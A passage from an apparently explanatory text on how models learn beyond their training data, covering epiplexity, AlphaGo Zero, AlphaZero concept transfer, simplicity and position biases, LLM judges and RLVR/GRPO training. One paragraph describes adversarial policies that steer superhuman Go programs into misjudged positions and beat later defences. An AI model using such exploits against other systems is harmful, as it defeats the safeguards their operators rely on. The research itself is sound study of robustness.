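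The other experiment tests the idea that a model trained to predict data can at best copy the process that produced it. The researchers gave networks a table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols, with part of the table missing, followed by 512 symbols generated from the complete table. The program that generated the symbols only had to look up the probabilities, but to predict them well, the networks had to work out the missing entries from the sequence, and they learned to do so. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with a murder mystery, an example they quote from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The novelist may have picked the murderer before writing a word, but a reader has to infer the name from the clues. Training on a corpus can therefore teach a model a kind of inference that the people who wrote it never performed.

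More computation doesn't always reveal more structure. When networks could work through the intermediate rows of rule 54, those with enough computation suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped. They had probably learned the short rule and no longer had to learn the travelling patterns. The patterns are useful to an observer without enough computation to apply the rule 48 times, but they are not an additional fact about the world.

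Epiplexity also measures the amount of structure in data, whether or not that structure is true or useful. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. They estimate that web text has more epiplexity than chess games and far more than small images, but a large, elaborate and consistent set of horoscope tables could presumably score well too. Their work gives a good reason to reject step 5, because a reasoner with limited time can gain a great deal from processing what it already has. The data processing inequality still limits what such processing can add about the world.

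### Learning Go from its rules

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped that step and began with random play (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaZero later applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

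AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. It takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, P, and a value between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win. At the start its weights are random, so both outputs are worthless. Monte Carlo tree search then improves on the network's first guess by trying out continuations. Each trial, or simulation, starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest

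Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where N is how often the search has tried that move, Q is the average value of the positions it has found beyond it, and *c* is a constant. The Q term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves that the network likes but the search has neglected. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and that estimate feeds into Q for every move along the way.

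A small example shows how the search can overturn the network's first guess. Let *c* be 1, and suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.1, with the rest spread thinly over many other moves. Suppose also that the positions reached through A are consistently valued at 0.10, and those reached through B at 0.40. The first nine simulations all try A. By then A scores 0.28 and the untried B scores 0.30, so the tenth simulation tries B. Now B scores 0.56 and A scores 0.29, and B gets most of the simulations that follow. After 1,600 simulations, the search recommends B, although the network initially gave it a much lower probability than A.

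The program plays whole games against itself this way, and then trains the network on the results. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the training penalty as

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that discourages large weights. Here *v* is the network's value for a position, *z* is +1 or −1 depending on who won the game, *p* is the network's probability for each move, and π is the share of visits that the search gave it. The second part has the same form as the penalty for predicting the next token, except that the target comes from the search and not from anything a person wrote. The better network then makes the next round of searches better, and so on.

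The improvement ultimately comes from the rules, which determine who won regardless of the network's prediction. Training on these results makes the network's values more accurate, most easily for positions near the end of the game, and the search uses those values to choose better moves earlier on.

The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games. The researchers gave every program five seconds per move and measured its strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time.

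| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (same method, but started from human games) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

If the scale is accurate over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Even without search, it played nearly as well as a program that used search and had beaten a professional player. Training had evidently stored in the weights much of what the searches found.

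The phrase "without human knowledge" needs some qualification. Silver and colleagues list what they built into AlphaGo Zero: the legal moves, the way to score a finished game, a network structure that matched the grid of the board, and training that used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. They also designed the network using ideas from image recognition and chose the search settings by automatic tuning. But the program wasn't trained on any human games, so its judgement would have been the same if every Go player in history had played differently. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer variations they hadn't known. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board that human beginners learn early.

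None of this conflicts with the data processing inequality. The rules of Go determine which moves win, just as arithmetic determines the factors of 8,051, so a reasoner with unlimited time would already know both. Nobody has unlimited time, so the program made real discoveries.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Whether people can learn something from AlphaZero is a good test of whether it has knowledge or only calculates faster than they do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that many human chess concepts can be identified in the activity of its network, although it was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have.

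AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched for weighted sums of these numbers that were higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines its search had rejected. Each sum was a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if an earlier version of AlphaZero mostly failed on positions that illustrated it and could then learn it from examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped about a quarter of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently account for them better than human games did.

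Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted puzzles built on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Three of them improved from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5, each out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

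In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero would take two moves to get the bishop there, first threatening a knight so that Black pushes a pawn to drive the bishop away. The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king, and in one continuation that makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a concept that didn't transfer, which involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move before the lesson rejected it in a similar position afterwards.

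The evidence is encouraging but thin. There was no control group, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may just have prompted players to look for strange moves. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Since scores can change only by whole puzzles, that pattern implies a standard error of at least about 0.3. At best, the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

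Programs of this kind can also be badly wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit a superhuman Go program. The opponent was not especially good at Go, but it won by steering games into positions that the program misjudged. Tseng and colleagues later tested several defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and new attacks defeated them.

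A likely explanation is that a program trained on its own games encounters mostly positions that strong players would reach, and little in its training leads it to explore others. Those games are in effect a corpus, and they can leave the program with shared blind spots, as human writing can. Playing the position out under the rules would expose the mistake, but only if the program reaches that position.

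### Consequences and contingent facts

A statement is a consequence of the information a model has been given if it is true in every possible world that fits that information. If it is true in some of those worlds and false in others, it is contingent for that model. For example, the winning move in a chess position is a consequence of the rules, and a theorem is a consequence of its axioms. The result of an election is contingent, and so is the boiling point of a liquid for a model that has no other information about the liquid.

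Computation can reveal consequences and make better use of evidence about contingent facts, but it can't supply those facts. Suppose that all the evidence in a corpus, including every poll, supports a 90% chance that one of two candidates will win. A careless reader might estimate 70%, and more thought could bring the estimate up to 90%. The remaining 0.47 bits of uncertainty will last until the votes are counted. Likewise, although AlphaZero can work out the best reply to a move, it can't work out which move a particular opponent will play.

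This also limits how far computation can correct a mistake. If a misprint in the rules let knights move like bishops, self-play would produce a program that played superbly by the wrong rules, and nothing in its millions of games would reveal the error. Reasoning can expose a false premise when it contradicts another premise, as the star tables contradict the flat Earth. If the premises are all consistent, exposing the false one takes an observation.

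In practice, it can be hard for a reasoner to tell whether it lacks information or computation. The last row of rule 30 follows from the first, but the networks that Finzi and colleagues trained predicted it no better than chance. Similarly, a secret key may follow from an encrypted message but take too much computation to find. A reasoner without enough computing power has to treat the key as unknown, just as it treats the result of next year's election, even though a faster computer would help only with the key.

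A language model could learn a lot through computation alone, since a large corpus contains many premises that nobody has put together. It is less certain that the model will draw the right conclusions from them. AlphaZero has exact rules that determine the result of every finished game, and AlphaProof, a later system for mathematics, has a proof checker, but most subjects people write about have no such way to check a conclusion.

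### Simulating a physical system

A simulation seems to break this rule, because it produces facts about the physical world without anybody looking. A pendulum one metre long, swinging gently where gravity is 9.81 metres per second squared, takes

2π √(1 / 9.81) ≈ 2.006 seconds

to swing back and forth. Nobody needs to time it. But the length, the strength of gravity and the law itself all came from observation. Given these, the period is a consequence. If the only thing missing is the length, the period is contingent again, and no amount of computing will find it.

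A liquid's boiling point is likewise contingent for a model that has only the liquid's name. If the model also has the liquid's molecular structure, the air pressure and the laws of quantum mechanics, the boiling point follows from them in principle, though calculating it accurately may take too much computation. Whether a fact is contingent therefore depends on what the model already has, and a corpus full of physics makes many more facts computable than a corpus without it.

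In the extreme case that Finzi and colleagues consider, a computer large enough to simulate the processes that produce natural data could in principle replace all data with simulated data, and a short program might model an entire dataset by working up from the basic laws of physics. They think this would take more computation than any physically possible observer could perform. The laws also don't specify how things started, so simulating this particular planet, with its particular elections, would require an enormous number of measurements of its state at some moment.

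Those measurements would have to be extremely precise. If errors in a weather simulation double every two days, a mistake of 0.1 °C in today's temperature grows to nearly 13 °C in two weeks. Such a simulation can still show what the weather is usually like. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer who can't predict the exact state of a chaotic system may still learn how often each kind of state occurs.

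A simulation also reproduces any mistakes in the laws it uses. A flawless calculation from Newton's theory still gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and no further calculation from the theory alone would reveal the error. Detecting it requires comparing the result with astronomers' measurements, which a model might find in its corpus.

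## Preferences built into the network and its training procedure

Even accurate measurements fit more than one theory, so something other than the data has to determine which theory a learner adopts. The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if the rule is to double the last number, but with 7 if the rule is to add 1, then 2, then 3. Both rules fit the first three numbers, so a learner that answers 8 does so because of how it works. A fourth number would eliminate at least one of these rules, but countless other rules would fit all four numbers.

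A learner's inductive bias determines which rule it picks among those that fit its training data. In a language model, this bias can come from the architecture (how the network's parts connect and what they compute), the weights' starting values, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and the tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens).

### Why a learner needs a bias

Suppose a control panel has three lights, each on or off, and a learner has to predict which of the eight patterns set off an alarm. It has seen the results for six of them. There are four ways to fill in the other two that fit what it has seen, and each unseen pattern sets off the alarm in two of the four. A learner that gave all four equal weight would have to guess, even if the alarm had so far sounded exactly when the first light was on.

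In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested learners on rules that assign one of two outputs to each of the 128 patterns of seven on/off inputs. After 64 examples, 2⁶⁴ rules (about 2 × 10¹⁹) still fit, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the other 64 patterns. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner does equally badly when averaged over all possible rules, so a bias helps only if it suits the rules that actually occur.

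Bayes' rule shows how the bias and the data divide the work. For a rule *f* and training data S,

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S).

If the data contain no errors, P(S | f) is 1 for rules that fit the data and 0 for the rest. The data therefore eliminate the rules that don't fit, and P(f), the learner's preference before seeing any data, ranks those that remain. Real text contains many errors and inconsistencies, so for a language model the elimination is less clear-cut.

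### Random networks mostly compute simple rules

Neural networks turn out to have a strong bias towards simple rules before any training. Mingard and colleagues filled a ten-layer network with random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time, meaning which of the 128 patterns it labelled 1 and which 0. They measured a rule's complexity, K, by how far its string of 128 labels could be compressed. "Always 0" compresses to almost nothing, and a random-looking string hardly compresses at all. The probability of a rule fell roughly exponentially with its complexity,

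P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where *a* and *b* are constants and the sign means "at most about".

Roughly speaking, far more weight settings compute a simple rule than a complex one, because a complex rule needs many weights to have just the right values. For example, a network computes the rule "always output 0" whenever a large negative number in the last layer outweighs everything before it.

The strength of the bias matters because complex rules outnumber simple ones. About a million rules have a complexity of 20 bits, and about a trillion have a complexity of 40 bits. If each 40-bit rule is a millionth as likely as each 20-bit rule, the two groups are equally likely overall. If each is a thousandth as likely, the 40-bit group is a thousand times as likely, and a network will almost always end up with a complex rule.

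Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened the bias toward simple rules in one type of network by starting it with larger random weights. Both this version and the normal one learned 64 training patterns perfectly. When the true rule was simple, the version with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the other patterns. Both did poorly when the true rule was very complex. The paper concludes that the normal bias is just strong enough to offset the growth in the number of possible rules as complexity increases.

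The optimiser could have its own preference for simple rules, since it changes the weights in small steps and might reach those rules first. Researchers can test this by comparing trained networks with networks whose weights are drawn at random and kept only if they fit the data. Mingard and colleagues report that the two methods arrive at each rule with similar probability. In these networks, at least, most of the preference for simple rules comes from the architecture and the starting weights.

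### When simplicity hurts

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that traced the simplicity bias to the activation function, a curve that the network applies to individual numbers. The most familiar one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Teney and colleagues used software to design new activation functions for particular datasets. For image classification, the new functions brought little improvement, and some resembled functions that engineers already use.

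The new activation functions helped on other tasks by letting networks learn more complex rules. In a table of sales, for instance, the outcome may change abruptly from Saturday to Sunday, and such jumps are hard for ordinary networks to learn. Across 16 real tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method, but networks with the new activation functions matched them.

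There is similar evidence for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained a small transformer and a plainer network on a task called parity. The input is a row of bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of them contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is hard to learn because flipping any one of the hidden bits flips the label, so similar inputs give no hint. The transformer handled wrong labels better than the plainer network did. But it had trouble learning parities over long rows even with plenty of data, whereas the plainer network kept improving.

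Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. That is plausible, but the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate and extra measures against overfitting, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

One of Paren's results shows the optimiser's effect on learning. A transformer with twice the width, 30 times the data and twice the training steps learned worse than the smaller one. It saw each example about 21 times, compared with 320 for the smaller one, and did badly even on its training examples. The larger dataset slowed training so much that the network ran out of steps. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when Paren increased the steps in line with the data.

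Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied their method to transformers. The redesigned networks learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast as standard ones. A standard transformer that had learned to copy sequences of up to ten symbols failed completely on longer ones, and a redesigned network that encoded position differently did better. Few of these improvements carried over to other tasks, where many of the redesigned networks did worse than the standard one. The gains on English text and program code were small but did carry over. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers suit natural language better than code, and suit exact procedures badly.

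A preference for simple rules can also lead a model to a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason. Models may be using a shortcut when they answer the altered riddles that Fascendini and colleagues used. The rule "text like this has a trick answer" is simpler than checking whether each riddle contains a trick, and it works just as well on a corpus full of genuine riddles.

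### How tokens change the task

What is simple for a network also depends on how the data are presented. For example, a model that adds two numbers and writes the answer from left to right has to work out every carry before it writes anything, because the last digits can change the first digit of the answer. The first digit of 4999 + 5000 is 9, but the first digit of 4999 + 5001 is 1. If the numbers are written backwards, the model can add the units, write a digit and pass on the carry. Teney and colleagues note that the reversed version is easier for a transformer to learn, although the arithmetic is the same.

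Tokenisation can have a similar effect. If each digit is a token, the model can in principle learn one procedure for numbers of any length. If the tokeniser turns 4999 into a single token, the digits are no longer visible, and the model has to learn from many examples how that token relates to the one for 5000. Teney and colleagues cite earlier findings that the diversity of the data and the choice of tokeniser largely determine how well a language model performs.

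Tokenisation depends more on text than the rest of the network's design does, because most tokenisers are made from text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text. A different sample would give different tokens, and so would slightly change what the model learns easily.

### The causal mask and early tokens

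A transformer moves information between positions in the text through attention. At each layer, every position takes in a weighted average of the information across positions, and the network computes the weights from that information. A causal mask sets the weights of later positions to zero, because otherwise the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict during training.

This mask favours early tokens even if nothing else does. Imagine a text of four tokens and a network that gives equal attention to every position the mask allows. After one layer, the first position holds only the first token, because it can't look at anything else. The second position is half first token, the third is one-third first token, and the last is one-quarter. In the second layer, the last position averages these mixtures, so the first token's share becomes

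(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 25/48 ≈ 0.52.

| Weight of each token at the last position | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After two layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| After three layers | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| After two layers, if each position keeps half of what it held | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. In an attention-only network whose weights stay within certain limits, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about.

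Real transformers don't collapse like this, partly because they have residual connections, which add each layer's output to what the position already held. In the last row of the table, which is a simple model of this, the last token now has the most weight, the first has the next most, and the middle ones have the least. Trained language models often show the same pattern. They tend to use information at the start or end of a long text better than information in the middle, which is known as the "lost in the middle" effect.

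Researchers disagree about whether the training data has to contribute to this U-shape. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list and report its label. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the networks still favoured earlier positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly. The U-shape appeared only when every match in the training data was at the beginning or the end of the list.

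Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute much more to the architecture. They predicted how much influence each position has in ten trained models by combining the mask, the position encoding (the signal that tells the network where each token stands) and the residual connections. In 30 comparisons, their predictions differed from the measured influence by an average of 0.09, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). Leaving out the residual connections raised the average to 0.62. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reports that the U-shape is present at the start of training and persists through the first 100 steps in one small model.

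These results are good evidence that the data aren't needed to produce a U-shape, but they don't show that the data have no effect in a finished model. A hundred steps is a tiny part of training, and Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the strength of the residual connections in models that had already learned from text. The results also don't establish how far a token's influence explains whether the model finds the right answer.

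### Judges and the order of the answers

People often use language models to compare two answers, including to produce rewards for training other models. If the answers swap places, the verdict should switch between "first" and "second". *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this on 1,120 pairs. The verdict failed to switch 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Random verdicts would fail to switch about half the time, so Llama's verdict often depended on the order of the answers rather than their content.

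*BayesJudge* (2026) found a preference for the second answer, whereas a bias caused by the causal mask should make most judges favour the first. Among the comparisons in which the order changed the outcome, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever answer came second in both orderings in 794 of 908 cases, and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second answer, in 273 of 329 cases. Yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions. Its architecture was presumably the same in both studies, so the task or the wording of the prompt must have affected the direction of its preference.

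None of these studies measures how much of the effect comes from the architecture and how much from the data. Wu and colleagues come closest with an experiment on small networks, in which the architecture alone produced a preference for early positions and biased training data added one for the end. The architecture likely makes some asymmetry hard to avoid. With a causal mask, for example, the network can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. How large the asymmetry becomes, and which answer it favours, probably depends mostly on training and on the prompt. A proper test would train models on the same corpus with different masks, and models with the same mask on corpora that differ in where the better answer tends to appear.

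The order in which two options are presented can also determine whether a model notices a flaw in one of them. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between original research and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 often chose correctly in one order but not the other. In 92.0% of these cases, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that position matters most when the two answers are close in quality. The order of two repairs to the `best` program may make little difference if only one works, but it could easily decide the verdict if both work and the question is which is better code.

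### Training on cellular automata before text

Developers can also try to install a useful bias by training the network on something other than language first. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) started by training a model on patterns of coloured cells, generated by a two-dimensional relative of the automata that Finzi and colleagues used. The grids have 12 × 12 cells, each in one of ten states, and a small network with random weights sets each cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its neighbours. Every sequence uses a new random rule, so the model has to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. Lee and colleagues kept only sequences that don't compress too easily, and turned each 2 × 2 patch of cells into a token.

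The models trained first on 164 million of these tokens and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. Across models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, the first stage lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by up to 6%, or about 0.09 bits per token. The models also reached the same perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Reasoning improved modestly. Given 32 attempts at each problem in a set of school mathematics questions, the models solved 37.9% of them, compared with 36.6% without the first stage.

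Automata worked better than text as first-stage training data, even when the rival model trained on ten times as many tokens of text. Since the grids contain no words or facts about the world, Lee and colleagues suggest that much of what a model gains from text comes from its structure rather than its meaning. If so, a model could learn part of what it needs to read human writing from other kinds of data.

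Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, give good reason to doubt this. They repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a similar improvement, 5.4%. Then they changed only the size of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. With this change, the model without automata improved by 9.0%, and the model that had started on automata did no better. Much of the apparent benefit came from comparing the method with a badly initialised network.

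When Stern and colleagues trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, a first stage on automata still helped compared with the best alternative. So did a first stage on a formal language in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket, as in ([()][]). By a billion tokens of text, the advantage had gone. The first stage also takes computation, and using that computation to train on text instead always gave predictions at least as good, even when this meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

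The models also got worse at predicting automata as soon as training on text began. The same kind of forgetting happened after a first stage on program code, most of whose tokens also occur in ordinary text, so the cause was probably not just that the models had stopped predicting the automata's symbols. Mixing automata into the whole of training prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve the predictions of text.

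Stern and colleagues' largest model had 881 million parameters, so they haven't ruled out a benefit for the 3-billion-parameter models that Lee and colleagues trained. But Stern and colleagues found no sign that the method improves with scale. Their results also fit Bayes' rule, by which a bias matters less as a model sees more text, because the text leaves fewer rules for the bias to choose between.

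### What a built-in preference can and cannot correct

A causal mask or an activation function is the same whatever corpus the developers use, so its influence doesn't come from that corpus. That influence still depends partly on people, because engineers arrived at today's designs by trying many and keeping those that worked on human text and pictures. Teney and colleagues think this is why the standard activation functions suit image classification so well.

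A built-in preference carries no information about any particular fact unless it is combined with data. For example, the compiled program returns either 0 or −1. The model's architecture is the same in both cases, so it can't indicate which value is correct. At most, it can make the model guess the same way every time.

Even then, a preference for simple rules can help or hurt a model's accuracy. In the flat-earth society, it could help a model predict the heights of stars. But always writing "flat" after "The shape of the Earth is" is also a very simple rule, so the preference could also help the model repeat the society's error.

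Some built-in preferences are mistakes. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that untrained transformers given random sequences strongly preferred certain tokens as the next one, and that which tokens they preferred depended on their random starting weights. Traces of the preference survived training well enough to distinguish models that differed only in those starting weights. Human authors had no influence on this preference, and there is no reason to trust it.

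A bias towards the first or second answer is easy to expose by swapping the answers, because their order shouldn't matter. A bias towards simple rules is harder to test for, since the simpler rule is often right. Checking whether it is right in a given case requires a fact about which the competing rules give different answers.

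## Rewards from tests and proofs

A verifier can supply a fact about a program that doesn't depend on what forum posters think of it or how easily a network learns it. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list fails a test on −4, −1 if it starts `best` at 0, because it returns 0, but passes if it starts `best` at the first number.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using rewards from a verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a comparison with a known answer. An output typically gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

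### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Some reinforcement learning methods train a second network to estimate the baseline, the reward that a typical attempt would earn. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, uses the average reward of several attempts at the same problem instead. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this saves the memory that the second network would need, but developers often run it with far more attempts per problem. One round goes like this:

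1. The model makes several attempts at a problem.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward.
3. The training procedure converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the group as a whole.
4. The procedure adjusts the weights so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

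For pass-or-fail rewards, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage of attempt *i* as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a function that returns the largest number in a list, and two of them pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token in a passing attempt gets the same +1.73, including those in a pointless comment. But over many attempts, pointless comments should appear at about the same rate in failures as in passes, so their effects mostly cancel.

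If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in a thousand has a 0.8% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. RLVR therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the training problems some of the time. Researchers dispute whether RLVR adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

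Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare results. A single pass among eight attempts gets +2.65, while each of four passes among eight gets +1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this division and a similar adjustment for answer length as biases, and proposes dropping both. GRPO also caps how much a single update can gain by changing an attempt's probability, and penalises moving away from a reference copy of the model.

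### How much a pass or a fail conveys

During RLVR, a model sees a correct program only if it writes one itself, whereas fine-tuning on example answers shows it correct programs directly. The model can therefore find a method nobody would have demonstrated, but each test result provides very little information.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, put a number on this. With *k* attempts at a problem, the rewards carry *k* · H(R) bits, where H(R) is the entropy of a single reward, meaning how uncertain it is before the verifier runs. A pass-or-fail reward has an entropy of at most one bit, so *k* attempts carry at most *k* bits. In the example, a quarter of the attempts pass, and

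H(R) = −0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits,

so the eight verdicts carry about 6.5 bits. The eight programs may run to thousands of tokens, but the model wrote them itself, and without the verdicts they contain no new information about which programs work.

A written solution carries more information than a reward. A 200-token solution carries 100 bits if each token gives the model half a bit of information. Much of that information is about the author's wording and layout, and nothing in the solution marks which parts matter. Morris and colleagues argue that a model learning by imitation has to store all of it, whereas a reward carries little information but relates only to success. If they are right, reinforcement learning should work even when a model has hardly any room to store what it learns.

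They tested this by freezing the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, and adding a correction controlled by a handful of adjustable numbers. The frozen weights and some fixed random numbers determine what each adjustable number does. The model trained on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school word problems, going through the set three times and attempting each problem four times per pass. An attempt earned a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the known one. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to imitate written solutions.

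| Adjustable numbers | Score after reinforcement learning | Score after imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The correction consists of thirteen 16-bit numbers, which take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, the same space as 26 characters of plain English. The verdicts in the whole run could have carried up to 90,000 bits.

It's hard to see how 26 bytes could contain the methods of school arithmetic, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed, mostly from its training text. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already there and that training with rewards may only have changed the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. Such a small change could have a large effect because it was made to a network with billions of weights that had already learned from text. The rewards selected one of at most 2²⁰⁸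 slight variations on that network.

The size of the gain is less certain. In a second experiment, which used harder training problems, the same model's listed score on GSM8K before training is 88.2%, not 76%, and training 13 numbers raised it to 91.8%. The starting score evidently depends on how the questions are asked and the answers marked, so some of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may have come from learning to answer in the expected form. The second experiment also included harder tests, where form is less likely to explain the whole gain. Across six sets of problems, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training changed 13 numbers, and to 55.2% when it could change every weight.

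The result also varies between models. A Llama model barely improved with fewer than five adjustable numbers and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. They tested only mathematics, and although a small correction was enough for these problems, longer training on harder ones might add more.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

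The best-known demonstration that reinforcement learning can work without example solutions is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek used GRPO to train a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without the usual fine-tuning on examples first. The prompt told the model to reason before answering, and the model attempted each question 16 times. One reward depended on whether the answer was correct, which was checked by comparing final answers in mathematics with the known ones and by running code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for using the required format. Neither reward scored the content of the reasoning.

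The model's share of correct answers on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the score for single attempts as 71.0%.

The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also wrote longer reasoning as training went on. It increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives, and at one stage it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, but Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 Base already second-guessed itself at times before any reinforcement learning. Training seems to have made more frequent a behaviour the model had learned from text, where people also stop and correct themselves.

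The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts. At one bit each, the verdicts on correctness would take up about 0.67 megabytes, less than most phone photographs. Yet the model became much better at mathematics, so the training must have relied heavily on what the model already contained. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that such models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation.

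The researchers skipped the example solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might hold the model back. The results don't show whether they were right. A version that first learned from several thousand conversational examples and then went through similar reinforcement learning scored 74.0% on the AIME, not far below the 77.9% of the model trained without example solutions, and the two runs differed in other ways.

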